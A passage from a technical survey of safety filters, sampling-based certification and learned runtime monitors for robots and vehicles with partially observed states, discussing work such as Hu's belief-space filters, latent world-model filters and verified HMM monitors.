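For larger problems, Hu and colleagues replace the grid with adversarial reinforcement learning. One network estimates the safety value of z, a second learns to choose robot actions that raise it, and a third learns to choose opponent actions that lower it. After each simulated step, training moves the estimate for z towards the smaller of the present margin and the estimated value of the next state. If the opponent chooses an action outside Û(z), the simulator replaces it with one inside. Training uses a version of the recursion that gives less weight to the distant future.

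The simulator only has to update the belief, so the method can also use a predictor that has no simple equation. Hu and colleagues demonstrate this with Motion Transformer, a large pre-trained network that predicts how road users will move. The largest problems have a joint physical and belief state of about 200 dimensions. That is too many for a grid, so the value function has to be approximated, and the theorem behind the filter no longer applies because it requires the exact one. In *From Gambits to Assurances*, Hu (2025) calls the 200-dimensional analysis approximate and notes that it is hard to build safety assurances into neural filters.

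The 2026 paper returns to the example of the car and the person crossing, now with 18 dimensions. Five describe the car, two the person's position, two the belief about the person's type and nine the belief about their destination. In 1,000 runs against an opponent trained to cause failures, the car with the belief-space filter stayed safe in 94.3 per cent and finished within ten seconds in 99.8 per cent. With a filter trained the same way on only the physical state, it stayed safe in 77.7 per cent and finished within ten seconds in 37.6 per cent.

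The figure of 77.7 per cent is surprisingly low. A filter that allows for every action should be the more cautious of the two, and this one never failed on the five-dimensional grid. The network may have approximated the filter's value function badly, or many runs may have started outside the filter's smaller safe set. A sound recursion therefore doesn't guarantee that a learned filter is safe, so the trained network itself needs testing.

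### Why 688 runs are enough

A designer can certify the finished filter without analysing the network. Hu uses a method by Lin and Bansal that draws N independent starting states from the learned safe set, simulates the system from each and counts the failures.

Suppose the true failure rate is above 1 per cent. Each run is then safe with probability below 0.99, so N independent runs are all safe with probability below 0.99ᴺ, which is 0.00099 for N = 688. If all 688 runs stay safe, the designer can therefore conclude with 99.9 per cent confidence that the failure rate is at most 1 per cent.

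This calculation does not depend on the dimension of the state or the size of the network. Greater confidence requires few extra runs, and 1,146 are enough for 99.999 per cent. Lower failure rates require many more, with about 6.9 million failure-free runs needed to show a rate of at most one in a million with 99.9 per cent confidence.

If k runs fail, the certified failure rate ε has to satisfy

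Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of N, and 1 − β is the confidence. The left side is the probability of seeing at most k failures if the true rate were ε. With k = 0 it reduces to (1 − ε)ᴺ, as above. Allowing one failure raises the number of runs needed from 688 to 920.

Like the earlier test with 299 starting points, this one doesn't show that any particular state is safe. The bound may also fail if the robot's actual starting points follow a different distribution. If no starting point becomes more than ten times as likely as it was in the test, a failure rate of 1 per cent can rise to at most 10 per cent. If some become more than a hundred times as likely, the bound no longer guarantees anything.

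Such large changes are easy to produce in high dimensions. Suppose a designer draws 18 variables independently and uniformly, but in operation each stays in the lower half of its range. The starts that occur in operation then fill only 1/262,144 of the sampled space. The 688 test runs would probably include none of them, and the filter could fail from every such start without contradicting the certificate. The number of runs needed doesn't depend on the dimension, but the choice of starting distribution matters more as the dimension grows.

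### Certifying only where inference works

Hu applied this test to the 18-dimensional filter, with 20,000 starts, ten-second runs and 99.999 per cent confidence. With δ = 0.1, 438 runs failed, which certifies a safety rate of at least 97.34 per cent.

Inference failed in 475 runs, meaning the person did something outside Û(z), and 338 of these runs ended in a safety failure. Among the other 19,525 runs, only 100 did. A designer could certify a higher rate by raising δ, which shrinks the safe set everywhere. With δ = 0.7 the certified rate is 98.7 per cent, but the filter then rejects many starts from which it would have kept the car safe.

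Hu instead used a million simulated examples to train a classifier that predicts from the starting state whether inference will hold for the whole run. On a separate test set, the classifier rejected 4.67 per cent of starts and misclassified 0.92 per cent. The part of the safe set that the classifier accepts is the trusted inference region, and Hu repeated the test in that region with 20,000 new starts.

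| Where the runs start | Failures | Failures with wrong inference | Certified safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned safe set | 438 | 338 | 97.34% |
| Trusted inference region | 107 | 101 | 99.21% |

Failures with correct inference also fell, from 100 to 6, so the classifier seems to reject starts that are difficult for other reasons. The certificate holds even if the classifier is inaccurate, because the test counts every failure in the region that the classifier accepts. A poor classifier would lower the certified rate or reject more starts.

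The 99.21 per cent applies only to accepted starts. For the others, the car has to hand control to the driver or switch to a more cautious filter. The certificate also covers only one simulated opponent policy, which Hu trained to cause failures. Hu expects less aggressive people to cause no more failures than this opponent, but bases this on experiments, not the theorem. Real people might also react to the filter's actions in ways that change the distribution of runs, which Hu's assumptions rule out. The 200-dimensional filter has no such certificate, and Hu leaves tests with transformer-based predictors to future work.

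### Keeping most of the particles safe

Vahs and colleagues use a barrier function designed by hand for a robot that knows its own state, rather than learning a safety function over beliefs. They represent the belief by thousands of particles, and their filter applies the barrier function to each particle. If there are 8,000 particles and the permitted risk between two measurements is 0.01, the filter has to keep 7,921 of them out of the unsafe area. Conformal prediction then implies that the true state also stays out with probability at least 0.99. The filter finds the control closest to the planned one that satisfies the barrier condition for these 7,921 particles.

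This is how it handles beliefs with more than 10,000 dimensions. Each condition involves only the few coordinates of one particle, so that number isn't comparable with the 200 dimensions in Hu's work, where a single network has to learn a function of all 200 together.

Two other layers sit above the filter. One steers the average of the particles towards the goal, as if the robot's position were known. The other is a function that guides the robot towards less uncertainty, and it is the only learned part. Reinforcement learning trains it with a penalty for each step and for the size of the region that probably contains the robot. The safety guarantee doesn't depend on this layer, but if the layer is wrong, the robot may not reach its goal.

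The guarantee depends on several other assumptions. The models of the motion and the sensor have to be correct, and the particles have to be independent samples from the true belief, which is only approximately true of a particle filter. A control that satisfies all the conditions must always exist, and a new measurement must never turn a safe belief into an unsafe one.

Vahs and colleagues simulated two main tasks 100 times each. In Lightdark, the robot moves along a line and gets its best position readings right next to the unsafe area. In Antenna, it moves in a plane and measures only its distance from an antenna. The table shows the share of runs that reached the goal safely.

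| Controller | Lightdark | Antenna |
|---|---|---|
| Best tree-search planner | 0.56 | 0.00 |
| Goal layer and safety filter | 0.51 | 0.05 |
| Goal and information layers, no filter | 0.03 | 0.40 |
| All three layers | 0.99 | 0.95 |

In Lightdark, gathering information without the filter nearly always took the robot into the unsafe area. In Antenna, the robot usually got stuck when it used the filter without gathering information. The comparison with the planners is less conclusive because they solve a different problem, maximising expected reward subject to a limit on expected cost.

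In a third task, a robot finds its position by bumping into walls. Vahs and colleagues had to allow a risk of 0.1 per measurement, because otherwise the robot wouldn't move. With 50 measurements in a ten-second run, the guaranteed probability of safety is only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005. The observed safety rate was much higher, with between 87 and 97 of 100 runs staying safe, depending on how strongly the controller favoured gathering information.

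Their formula for choosing the risk per measurement also seems to contain an error. For a total risk of δ over M measurements, it gives 1 − δ^(1/M), while their own bound requires 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/M). With a total risk of 0.01 and 50 measurements, the printed formula allows a risk of 0.088 per measurement instead of 0.0002. At the correct value, the filter would have to keep all 8,000 particles safe.

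The learned layer was also checked on a small example with two particles. The guarantee of reaching the goal requires a measure of uncertainty to fall by a minimum amount on average at every belief where the robot is still too uncertain. A weaker version of this condition held at 98.2 per cent of the sampled beliefs, and a stricter version held at 95 per cent. Every simulated run still succeeded, but the theorem requires the condition to hold at all such beliefs.

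Vahs and colleagues also ran the controller on a platform that floats on air bearings to imitate weightlessness. The platform was given the map and had to find its position by detecting impacts with the walls. The filter ran 50 times a second with 8,000 particles, and they used the learned layer from simulation unchanged. They describe individual successful runs but give no failure rate.

### One error radius for the whole run

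A robot that tracks its position well may not need particles. The controller in *Control Barrier--Value Functions under Partial Observability* keeps a single estimate x̂ far enough from every obstacle to allow for the estimation error. It replaces the margin at x̂ with the lowest margin at any state within the error radius r. The value function's input then has the same number of dimensions as the physical state.

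A control barrier–value function B(x̂, t) is a safety value function for a run with a fixed end time. Over a short time h, its recursion is approximately

B(x̂, t) = min { ℓ(x̂, t), e^(γh) · max over u of min over d of B(x̂′, t + h) },

where ℓ is the reduced margin, d is the disturbance, x̂′ is the next estimate and γ is a constant that the designer chooses. With γ = 0, this is the ordinary recursion with a deadline. A positive γ gives a rule that a filter can apply at every moment, which is that B may fall, but no faster than γB per second. With γ = 1, a value of 0.5 may fall at a rate of 0.5 per second, and a value of zero may not fall at all. The filter chooses the control closest to the planned one that obeys this rule.

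The test system is a point robot moving in a plane around circular obstacles. Its state has four dimensions, two for position and two for velocity. It measures only its position, with an error of up to 0.1 in each direction, and disturbances can change its velocity by up to 0.1 per second in each direction. To find the radius, the paper simulates 500 runs of five seconds and records the largest estimation error in each. For a target of 95 per cent, the radius is the 476th smallest of these errors, 0.0742.

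This calibration requires the true state, which is easy to obtain in a simulator but not always on a road. It also requires exchangeability between the calibration runs and later ones, so the paper calibrates with the filter switched on and repeats the process until the radius settles. In this example the control cancels out of the estimation error, so changing the filter doesn't change the errors. This wouldn't hold for a camera whose accuracy depends on where the robot goes.

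The paper reports that more than 95 per cent of test runs were safe but doesn't give the number of runs. Its method computes the value function on a grid, without a neural network, so the usual limit on the number of dimensions still applies.

The guarantee needs a bound on how fast the estimation error can grow between samples, and the paper's value of 0.0146 per second also looks too small. The permitted disturbances alone can change the velocity error by about 0.14 per second. Correcting the bound would enlarge the radius only slightly, because samples are 0.02 seconds apart, but without the correction the proof doesn't cover the time between samples.

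A larger risk comes from the kind of disturbance used in calibration. The simulator draws disturbances at random, so they mostly cancel out. A steady wind could push the robot in one direction at the permitted 0.1 for the whole five seconds. Because the estimator never uses its measurements to correct the velocity, its velocity estimate would then be wrong by 0.5, almost seven times the calibrated radius.

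## Safety filters in the latent state of a world model

The filters over beliefs in the previous section need a known model or a simulator of how the robot moves. Nobody has one for many household tasks. Suppose a robot arm has to pick up an open bag of sweets without spilling any. To model this, an engineer would have to describe the shape of the soft bag, the position of every sweet and the way the sweets slide when the bag tilts, and the cameras can't see most of this. It is much easier to record camera images and the robot's actions, and to label the images that show a spill.

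A world model is a neural network that learns from such recordings. It encodes observations into a latent state, a list of numbers that replaces the unknown physical state, and predicts how actions change the latent state. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) presents a safety filter that uses only the latent state.

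### From camera pictures to an override

Nakamura and colleagues use two kinds of world model. In simulation, the encoder combines the latest observation with the model's prediction from the previous step, so the latent state can carry information from earlier pictures. On the real robot, the model predicts from the last three observations.

A second network, the failure classifier, assigns each latent state z a number ℓ(z), which should be positive for a safe state and negative for a failure. A safe example adds max(0, δ − ℓ(z)) to the training loss and a failure adds max(0, δ + ℓ(z)), so an example adds nothing once ℓ(z) has the correct sign and is at least δ from zero.

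The classifier recognises a spill only when it is visible, which is too late to prevent it. The filter therefore uses the safety value from the previous section, with the classifier in place of the distance to an obstacle and the world model in place of the equations of motion:

V(z) = min { ℓ(z), max over a of E[V(z′)] }.

Here z′ is the latent state that the world model predicts after action a, and E averages over the predictions if they are random. Reinforcement learning approximates V and a safety policy that chooses the action with the highest value. It trains both on imagined runs, which start from the encoding of a recorded observation and continue with the world model's predictions. In one experiment these runs stop after 25 steps, before the predictions drift too far from the recorded data. This training doesn't require the robot to spill more sweets, but the recordings must already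 contain some spills, or the world model could not predict them.

At run time, as in the previous section, the safety policy takes over from a person or any other controller whenever the value of the predicted next latent state is at or below a threshold ε. In theory ε can be zero, but a positive threshold allows for numerical errors and delays. Nakamura and colleagues used 0.3 on the real robot.

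### A car, three blocks and a bag of Skittles

They first tested the filter on a problem small enough to solve exactly. A simulated car drives at constant speed and has to steer around a circular obstacle, and the filter receives only a picture and the car's heading. The filter misclassified 2.4 per cent of the states, compared with 1.9 per cent for a filter that learned from the true state. Only 0.3 per cent were unsafe states that it classified as safe. From 250 starting points where an exact controller can avoid the obstacle, the latent filter's safety policy avoided it from 240, and the other filter's policy from 246.

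This result depends on recordings that cover all the car's actions. When Nakamura and colleagues omitted right turns from the recordings, the filter classified a state as unsafe whenever only a right turn could save the car.

In a second simulation, a robot arm lifts a block from between two others, which it may push and tilt but not knock over. Its controller was trained with a penalty for knocking them over, but the arm still did so in 36 per cent of 50 runs. The filter reduced this to 20 per cent and raised the success rate from 64 to 80 per cent. With a competing filter that estimates the risk of failure, at its stricter setting, the arm knocked blocks over in 22 per cent of runs but left the task unfinished in 70 per cent.

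For the real robot, Nakamura and colleagues recorded 1,300 runs with an open bag of Skittles, including 150 demonstrations that ended in a spill. They trained a controller to lift the bag by the wrong end. It spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, and only one Skittle fell in three of those four. The filter did not hinder a well-trained controller. It also worked with Skittles bags of other colours and with a new tablecloth, but it failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag, probably because the world model's predictions were wrong for these stiffer bags.

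### What remains of the proof

The recursion still has a unique solution for a given world model and classifier, provided it discounts the future slightly. The filter also keeps the same structure. If the world model were deterministic, and the model, the classifier and the undiscounted value were all exact, every action the filter accepted would leave the robot a way to avoid failure.

The world model learns from a limited set of recordings, and nobody has bounded its errors. On the real robot, the latent state has 98,304 numbers, too many to compute the value on a grid, so the value is only an approximation. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that, for these reasons, their implementation lacks formal assurances.

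When the predictions are random, averaging over them weakens the filter further. In the two-door problem, let ℓ be 1 while the agent is alive and −1 once it has met the tiger. After one growl, opening the opposite door is safe with probability 0.85, so the average of ℓ is 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70. A filter with a threshold of 0.4, as in the block experiment, permits this action despite the 15 per cent risk. With a recursion over the worst case, the value would be −1 and the filter would block the action. Nakamura and colleagues note that the filter could use the worst of several sampled predictions instead of the average.

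Hu's sampling test doesn't require an exact value function, but here the runs would have to use real bags, because runs simulated in the world model share its errors. With four failures in 15 runs, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the failure rate is about 8 to 55 per cent.

### One decision for two doors

The filter receives only the latent state and the proposed action. Even with an exact value function, it cannot distinguish two situations that the encoder maps to the same latent state.

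Suppose the agent in the two-door problem has a camera and a microphone, and its encoder keeps the picture of the closed doors but discards the sound. The latent state is then the same for both tiger positions and after every series of growls, so a filter that uses it must either permit or block opening the right door regardless of whether the tiger or the prize is there. The agent, acting on this latent state, either meets the tiger half the time or listens forever, although the growls would let it choose the safe door with probability 0.9698.

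A better classifier or more recordings would not help this encoder. The world model also shows no sign of a fault, because it correctly predicts that the picture stays the same while the agent listens and that an opened door reveals the tiger half the time.

*Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) proves that such a failure can be unlimited and undetectable. In its example, the encoder keeps one coordinate of a system and discards another, which grows exponentially unless it starts at zero. The true safety margin falls as the discarded coordinate grows. Two runs can have identical latent states and actions forever, while one stays safe and the other's safety margin falls without limit. The world model's error is zero in both, so no monitor that uses only latent states and actions can tell them apart.

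If the hidden part of the state settles down over time, a guarantee is possible. Let h(x) be the true safety margin and φ(z) a barrier function that the filter enforces on the latent state. Then

h(x) ≥ φ(z) − D(z) ≥ −(Lγ/α + D̄).

The world model's error is at most γ, L bounds the slope of φ, and α is the rate at which φ may fall. The fibre defect D(z) measures how far the true safety of reachable states with latent state z can fall below that of a reference state chosen from among them, and D̄ is its largest value. To guarantee that h stays above zero, the designer has to build both margins into the filter. The proof also requires the error bound to hold throughout the domain and φ not to exceed the true margin at each reference state.

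In one numerical example, the barrier value is 0.5 throughout, the fibre defect is 0.4, and the true margin can fall to 0.1. If the hidden coordinate settles more slowly, the true margin reaches zero while the barrier value stays at 0.5.

Model error is a poor guide to whether an encoder is suitable. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian trained 30 pairs of encoders for a cart that balances a pole on a short track. One encoder in each pair also had to make the cart's position recoverable from the latent state. This reduced the median estimated fibre defect from 0.803 to 0.032, although the average model error was higher, at 1.29 compared with 0.96. After both margins were subtracted, the estimated bound was still useful in some region for 29 of the 30 encoders with this extra task, but for none of the 29 usable encoders without it. However, the estimates come from samples, so they don't certify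 anything, and the encoders received the true physical state instead of images.

### Hot wax and opaque bottles

Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) demonstrated the problem on a real robot in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* The robot holds a pan of wax over a hotplate and has to lift it before the wax exceeds 72°C. An ordinary camera shows the temperature only indirectly, through melting. A filter with an ordinary and an infrared camera lifted the pan in all 20 trials, while a filter with only the ordinary camera lifted it in three.

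To measure the missing information, Kim and colleagues use the mutual information between an observation X and the safety label Y,

I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X).

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label, measured as entropy, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains once the observation is known. Dividing their difference by H(Y) gives the share of uncertainty that the observation removes, from 0 to 1. In the two-door problem, one growl removes 0.39 of the uncertainty about which door is safe. If the encoder discards the sound, this share falls to zero.

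For camera pictures, a linear classifier trained on the encoder's output gives a lower bound on the mutual information between that output and whether the picture is safe. The estimated share of the safety information captured was 0.22 for the ordinary camera and 0.80 for the infrared one. Accuracy was a less useful measure, because the classifier for the ordinary camera was right 87 per cent of the time but only 63 per cent when safe and unsafe pictures counted equally. Since the measure is a lower bound, a low share can also mean that the latent state contains information that a linear classifier cannot extract.

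Their remedy uses the infrared camera only in training. The encoder still receives only ordinary pictures, but the world model has to reconstruct both the ordinary and the infrared ones. The resulting filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. The share of information was 0.15, no higher than before, because the ordinary pictures still don't show the temperature. The filter had learned that lifting the pan helps, but not exactly when to do it, so it acted earlier, and at more variable temperatures, than the filter with both cameras.

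In a second task, the robot tilts an opaque bottle that is either empty or full of rice. The camera shows a spill once it has happened but can't show beforehand whether the bottle is full. In over half the cases where the next movement caused a spill, the world model with only a camera had predicted a spill with a probability below 0.2. When it also had a touch sensor, it made this mistake once in 50 trials.

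Kim and colleagues corrected for this by using conformal prediction to set the threshold for stepping in. For a target of wrongly accepting 12 per cent of spills, the permitted failure probability was 0.02 with the camera alone and 0.24 with touch. Each filter then let the robot spill rice in 7 of 50 trials with a full bottle. With an empty bottle, the filter with touch allowed the harmless pouring motion in 60 per cent of trials, compared with 18 per cent for the camera filter. The bound on wrongly accepted spills requires new runs to be exchangeable with the 50 spills used for calibration, and it does not limit how many safe actions the filter refuses.

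### How much caution a latent state forces

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) uses recorded actions labelled safe or hazardous to measure how many safe actions a filter has to refuse. It groups similar latent states and actions into cells. The overlap is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains a hazard. A filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts none of the recorded hazards has to refuse every cell that contains one, so the share of safe actions it refuses is at least the overlap. In the two-door problem without sound, opening the right-hand door is safe in half the runs and hazardous in the other half, all in the same cell, so the overlap for opening a door is 100 per cent.

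They used the overlap to compare three designs in a simulated maze, where a ball must avoid the walls and a block visible only to the camera. The first design adds a classifier to a finished world model. The second uses the safety labels in training the world model itself, and the third trains a separate encoder on the labels alone. All three filters use conformal thresholds meant to accept at most 2 per cent of hazards.

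| Design | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Hazards accepted | Block hazards accepted | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on the world model | 96–97% | 30.2% | 1.8% | 15.3% | 39% |
| Labels in world-model training | 94–96% | 31.8% | 2.1% | 11.6% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 16.1% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 72% |

The filters block fewer safe actions than the overlap suggests because their classifiers can give different outputs within a cell. The overlap also depends on the number of cells, but the separate encoder had the lowest overlap at every resolution tested.

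The world model had discarded information about the block. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, with the same action safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. The filter on the finished world model made the same decision in both scenes of every pair, while the filter with the separate encoder decided correctly in both scenes of 86 per cent of the pairs. The first filter still met its overall target of about 2 per cent, because most hazards came from the walls, but it accepted 15 per cent of the hazards caused by the block.

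Without a filter, the ball reached 72 per cent of the reachable goals, but 48 per cent of all episodes ended in a collision. The filter with a separate encoder reduced collisions to 7 per cent without reducing the share of goals reached. The ball collided even less often with the other two filters, largely because they often stopped it altogether.

These results come from one maze and one kind of world model, which learns to predict its own next latent state. A model that also reconstructs the images might keep information about the block in its latent state. The refusals also depend on how easily a classifier can learn from each representation. Even a classifier given the simulator's full state refused 26 per cent of safe actions, more than the classifier with the separate encoder did.

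The conformal bound applies to any encoder, but the designer must fix the encoder and classifier before calibration. Hazards met in use must be exchangeable with those in the calibration data, which came from random actions and not from the planner. A backup action, here braking, must also keep every recoverable state recoverable. Under these conditions, the probability of leaving the recoverable states in one step is at most 2 per cent. Summed over an episode of 60 actions, this bound exceeds 100 per cent, so the theorem gives no guarantee for a whole episode.

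### Treating the unfamiliar as unsafe

A world model can also go wrong because it has too little data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a simulated car approaching a dangerous area missing from the recordings. The world model predicts that the car will jump from there to a safe place, so an ordinary latent filter detects no danger.

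Their filter, UNISafe, trains several networks to predict the next latent state. Where the recordings are plentiful, the networks should agree, and where there are few, they tend to differ. The measure of uncertainty u is the entropy of their combined prediction minus the average entropy of their separate predictions. This removes the randomness that all the networks expect and leaves their disagreement. The filter then replaces ℓ(z) in the recursion with

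min { ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) },

where κ is a positive scaling factor. A prediction with uncertainty above ε therefore counts as a failure, and the safety policy learns to avoid unfamiliar situations before it reaches them.

In 1,000 simulated runs, a robot had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without the top one falling off. It failed in 41 per cent of runs without a filter, 30 per cent with the ordinary latent filter and 20 per cent with UNISafe. In Seo and colleagues' results, a variant that also counts ordinary randomness as uncertainty failed in 18 per cent of runs, although they describe UNISafe's failure rate as the lowest. The variant left the task unfinished in 28 per cent of runs, compared with 8 per cent for UNISafe. UNISafe also reduced failures when a real robot repeated 50 recorded sequences that had toppled a Jenga tower.

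UNISafe sets the threshold ε by conformal prediction on recorded runs. If new runs come from the same distribution, most of them will have most of their steps below ε, where the share of runs and the share of steps are both chosen in advance. This limits false alarms in familiar situations, but it doesn't bound how often the filter misses an unfamiliar situation or how often the robot fails.

It also doesn't solve the problem of the discarded sound. All the networks would predict that an opened door reveals the tiger half the time. They agree, so u is zero and the filter treats the situation as familiar. *When World Models Lie* (2026) uses new observations to estimate the world model's prediction error and corrects the safety value accordingly. This method has the same limit when the discarded information leaves no prediction error.

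Conformal prediction covers only one component in *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) as well. A user shows the robot a picture of what to avoid, and the filter adapts without retraining. Conformal prediction guarantees that the system recognises a state similar to the picture with at least a chosen probability. But the filter applies the resulting threshold to the learned safety value, and Agrawal and colleagues assume that the errors in that value are small.

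### Learned beliefs with bounded error

Another way to deal with hidden information is to learn the belief update. In *The Wasserstein Believer*, Avalos, Delgrange and colleagues (2023) train a latent model of a POMDP and a network that updates a belief over its latent states after each action and observation. The latent model also receives the true state during training, from a simulator or extra sensors, but in use the agent needs only its observations.

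Access to the true state can be used to detect an encoder that maps both tiger positions to the same latent state. The reward for opening a door is 10 if the prize is behind it and −100 if the tiger is, but the model can predict only one reward for that door from a single latent state. If the agent opens doors at random, the average error in the predicted reward is at least 55, however accurate the other predictions are.

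Avalos and colleagues bound the average difference between a policy's value in the real environment and its value in the latent model by

[L_R + L′_R + R L_τ + γK(L_P + L′_P + L_τ + L_O)] / (1 − γ), with K = R / (1 − γ).

L_R, L_P and L_O are the average errors in rewards, transitions and observations, and L_τ is the average error of the learned belief update. L′_R and L′_P compare the rewards and transitions of the true state with those of a state drawn from the learned belief. R is the largest absolute reward in the latent model, and γ is the discount factor.

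The bound requires that the environment almost surely resets in every run and that the agent can observe the reset. The bound is on expected reward, so a designer would have to express safety as a reward, for example −1 for a failure, as in CPLUS. With that reward and a discount factor of 0.95, the bound multiplies transition errors by 380.

This makes the bound on the difference in value very loose when the agent is uncertain, because L′_P stays above zero even if the learned belief is perfect. After one growl, the true tiger position and a position drawn from the correct belief differ with probability 0.255. If different latent states are a distance of 1 apart, L′_P is about 0.2 for the controller that waits for a lead of two. The bound is then over 70, although the actual difference can't exceed 1.

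The bound is also an average over the histories that the policy usually produces, and a dangerous history may be rare. A second theorem shows that histories with similar learned beliefs have similar values, but its error term is divided by the probability of each history. For a history with probability 0.001, this multiplies the errors by 1,000.

Avalos and colleagues train the belief network by minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence rather than the distance that appears in the theorems. Both measure the difference between two distributions. The divergence is easier to optimise, but it controls the distance only in a limiting case. Their agent was the only one of three that could remember a playing card from eight steps earlier, and it did well in a version of Space Invaders that hides the aliens' direction of movement. These experiments measured reward, not safety. Avalos and colleagues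 leave camera images to future work because updating the belief from them might need too much computation.

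## Learned runtime monitors for hidden states

A runtime monitor reads the observations and warns when the hidden state is probably dangerous. Unlike shields and safety filters, it doesn't restrict or choose the agent's actions, so a person or another component has to respond to the warning.

### The risk of a sequence of observations

In *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models*, van der Maas and Junges (2025) learn monitors and prove that the monitors warn exactly when they should. Their method needs a hidden Markov model (HMM), which is a POMDP without choices. The agent's controller is fixed, so the hidden state changes with known probabilities and produces observations.

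In their small example, a car is on a dry segment of road, on ice or off the road. The sensor reports "dry" on a dry segment and "icy" both on ice and off the road. From a dry segment, the car reaches ice with probability 0.9 and leaves the road with probability 0.1. From ice, it returns to a dry segment with probability 0.5, stays on ice with probability 0.25 and leaves the road with probability 0.25. A car that has left the road stays off it.

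The risk of a sequence of observations τ, called a trace, is

R(τ) = Σₛ Pr(s | τ) r(s),

where r(s) is a number that the designer gives each state to express how dangerous it is. Here r is 1 off the road and 0 elsewhere. After "dry, icy" the risk is 0.1. The trace "dry, icy, icy" has probability 0.55, of which 0.325 belongs to runs that end off the road, so its risk is 0.325 / 0.55 ≈ 0.59.

With a threshold of 0.25, the monitor has to warn after two icy readings in a row. A dry reading resets the risk to zero. A three-state finite automaton can do this by tracking whether there have been zero, one, or at least two icy readings since the last dry one.

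A missed alarm occurs when the monitor gives no warning for a trace whose risk is above the threshold, and a false alarm occurs when it warns for a trace whose risk is below it. Both are judged by the trace's risk, whatever the actual outcome. Giving no warning is therefore correct after "dry, icy", although one car in ten is already off the road by then, and warning is correct after "dry, icy, icy", although 41 per cent of cars are still on it.

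### Why learn an automaton

A monitor could update the belief after every observation and add up the risk. This gives the exact answer, but with 10,000 states one update takes up to 100 million multiplications, which may be too slow for a small on-board computer. An automaton looks up one table entry per observation. It is also fixed, so a designer can check it before use.

The table can be large, however. One of the models that van der Maas and Junges tested has 385 states and only 1,473 transitions, so a belief update takes little computation. The automaton they learned for it has 288 states, and with 325 possible observations, its table has 93,600 entries. The automaton needs less arithmetic than the belief update but more memory. They measured how long it takes to learn and check a monitor, but not how much time the monitor saves when it runs.

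There may also be no finite automaton that is correct for every trace. Suppose someone only listens in the two-door problem, and the monitor must warn whenever the tiger is behind the right-hand door with probability above 0.05. The monitor may then be silent only while growls from the left lead by at least two. A finite automaton cannot keep count of this lead, because the lead has no upper limit. Van der Maas and Junges avoid this problem by considering only traces up to a fixed length, the horizon. There are finitely many of these, so a correct automaton always exists.

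### How the monitor is learned and checked

The method learns the monitor with L*, the automata-learning algorithm that CPLUS is based on. It answers a membership query by computing the risk of one trace. For an equivalence query, it first tries a few hundred random traces, which quickly exposes most errors in early versions of the monitor. If these reveal no errors, an exact check searches all traces up to the horizon and either proves that the monitor classifies them correctly or returns a misclassified trace.

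To look for missed alarms, the check combines the HMM with the automaton and turns the next observation into a choice. A policy picks "dry", then "icy", then "icy", and it must pick the same observation in every state at a given step, so each policy corresponds to one trace. Whenever the hidden run doesn't produce the chosen observation, the process goes back to the start. For "dry, icy, icy", an attempt ends off the road with probability 0.325 and restarts with probability 0.45. The probability x of eventually ending off the road satisfies

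x = 0.325 + 0.45x,

which gives 0.59, the risk of the trace. PAYNT, the tool that searches families of controllers, can therefore search for a trace that has a high risk but triggers no warning. A similar search finds false alarms.

Checking a monitor is much harder than checking a controller. A controller's success probability is an average over all traces, which can be computed in polynomial time by solving linear equations. A monitor must be correct on every trace, and the number of traces grows exponentially with the horizon. Van der Maas and Junges prove that the problem is coNP-complete. In their proof, a trace assigns true or false to the variables of a logical formula, and its risk is the share of the formula's clauses it satisfies. Finding a trace with a risk of 1 therefore means finding values that satisfy the whole formula.

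If the learner finishes, the monitor has no missed or false alarms on any trace up to the horizon. CPLUS can run forever if its planner's policy needs unlimited memory. The fixed horizon rules that out here, so the learner fails to finish only if it runs out of time or computer memory.

### Monitors with hundreds of states

The experiments used either a single threshold of 0.3 or two thresholds. With two, the monitor must warn above 0.35, must not warn below 0.1, and may do either in between. The table shows some of the results, under a limit of 24 hours and 15 GiB of memory.

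| Model | HMM states | Observations | Horizon | Monitor states, one threshold | Minutes | Monitor states, two thresholds | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuel | 277 | 107 | 10 | 41 | 1 | 42 | 1 |
| Evade | 385 | 325 | 9 | 288 | 53 | 188 | 42 |
| Hidden-Incentive | 397 | 100 | 10 | 257 | 212 | 226 | 101 |
| Airport | 128 | 32 | 10 | 394 | 267 | 156 | 101 |
| Airport, larger | 235 | 50 | 10 | not finished | – | 554 | 311 |
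| Snakes and Ladders | 101 | 4 | 16 | 489 | 173 | 534 | 118 |

The largest HMM in the learning experiments had 470 states, and learning its monitor with two thresholds took ten and a half hours. The paper's introduction mentions HMMs with thousands of states, but in the learning and verification results, only the intermediate models built for the exact check are that large.

The horizon affects computation time more than the number of states in the model does. For the same 101-state model of Snakes and Ladders, learning took two seconds at a horizon of 10 and produced a monitor with 17 states. It took 16 minutes at a horizon of 14 (214 states) and almost three hours at 16 (489 states). In a version of the icy road with only three hidden states, checking a two-state monitor for false alarms took less than a second at a horizon of 10 but 21 minutes at 25.

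A short horizon also limits what the proof covers. After the last step the automaton may behave arbitrarily, and the learner treats longer traces as safe when it answers membership queries. A system that runs longer has to restart the monitor, and the proof then applies only if the system is back in the model's starting state.

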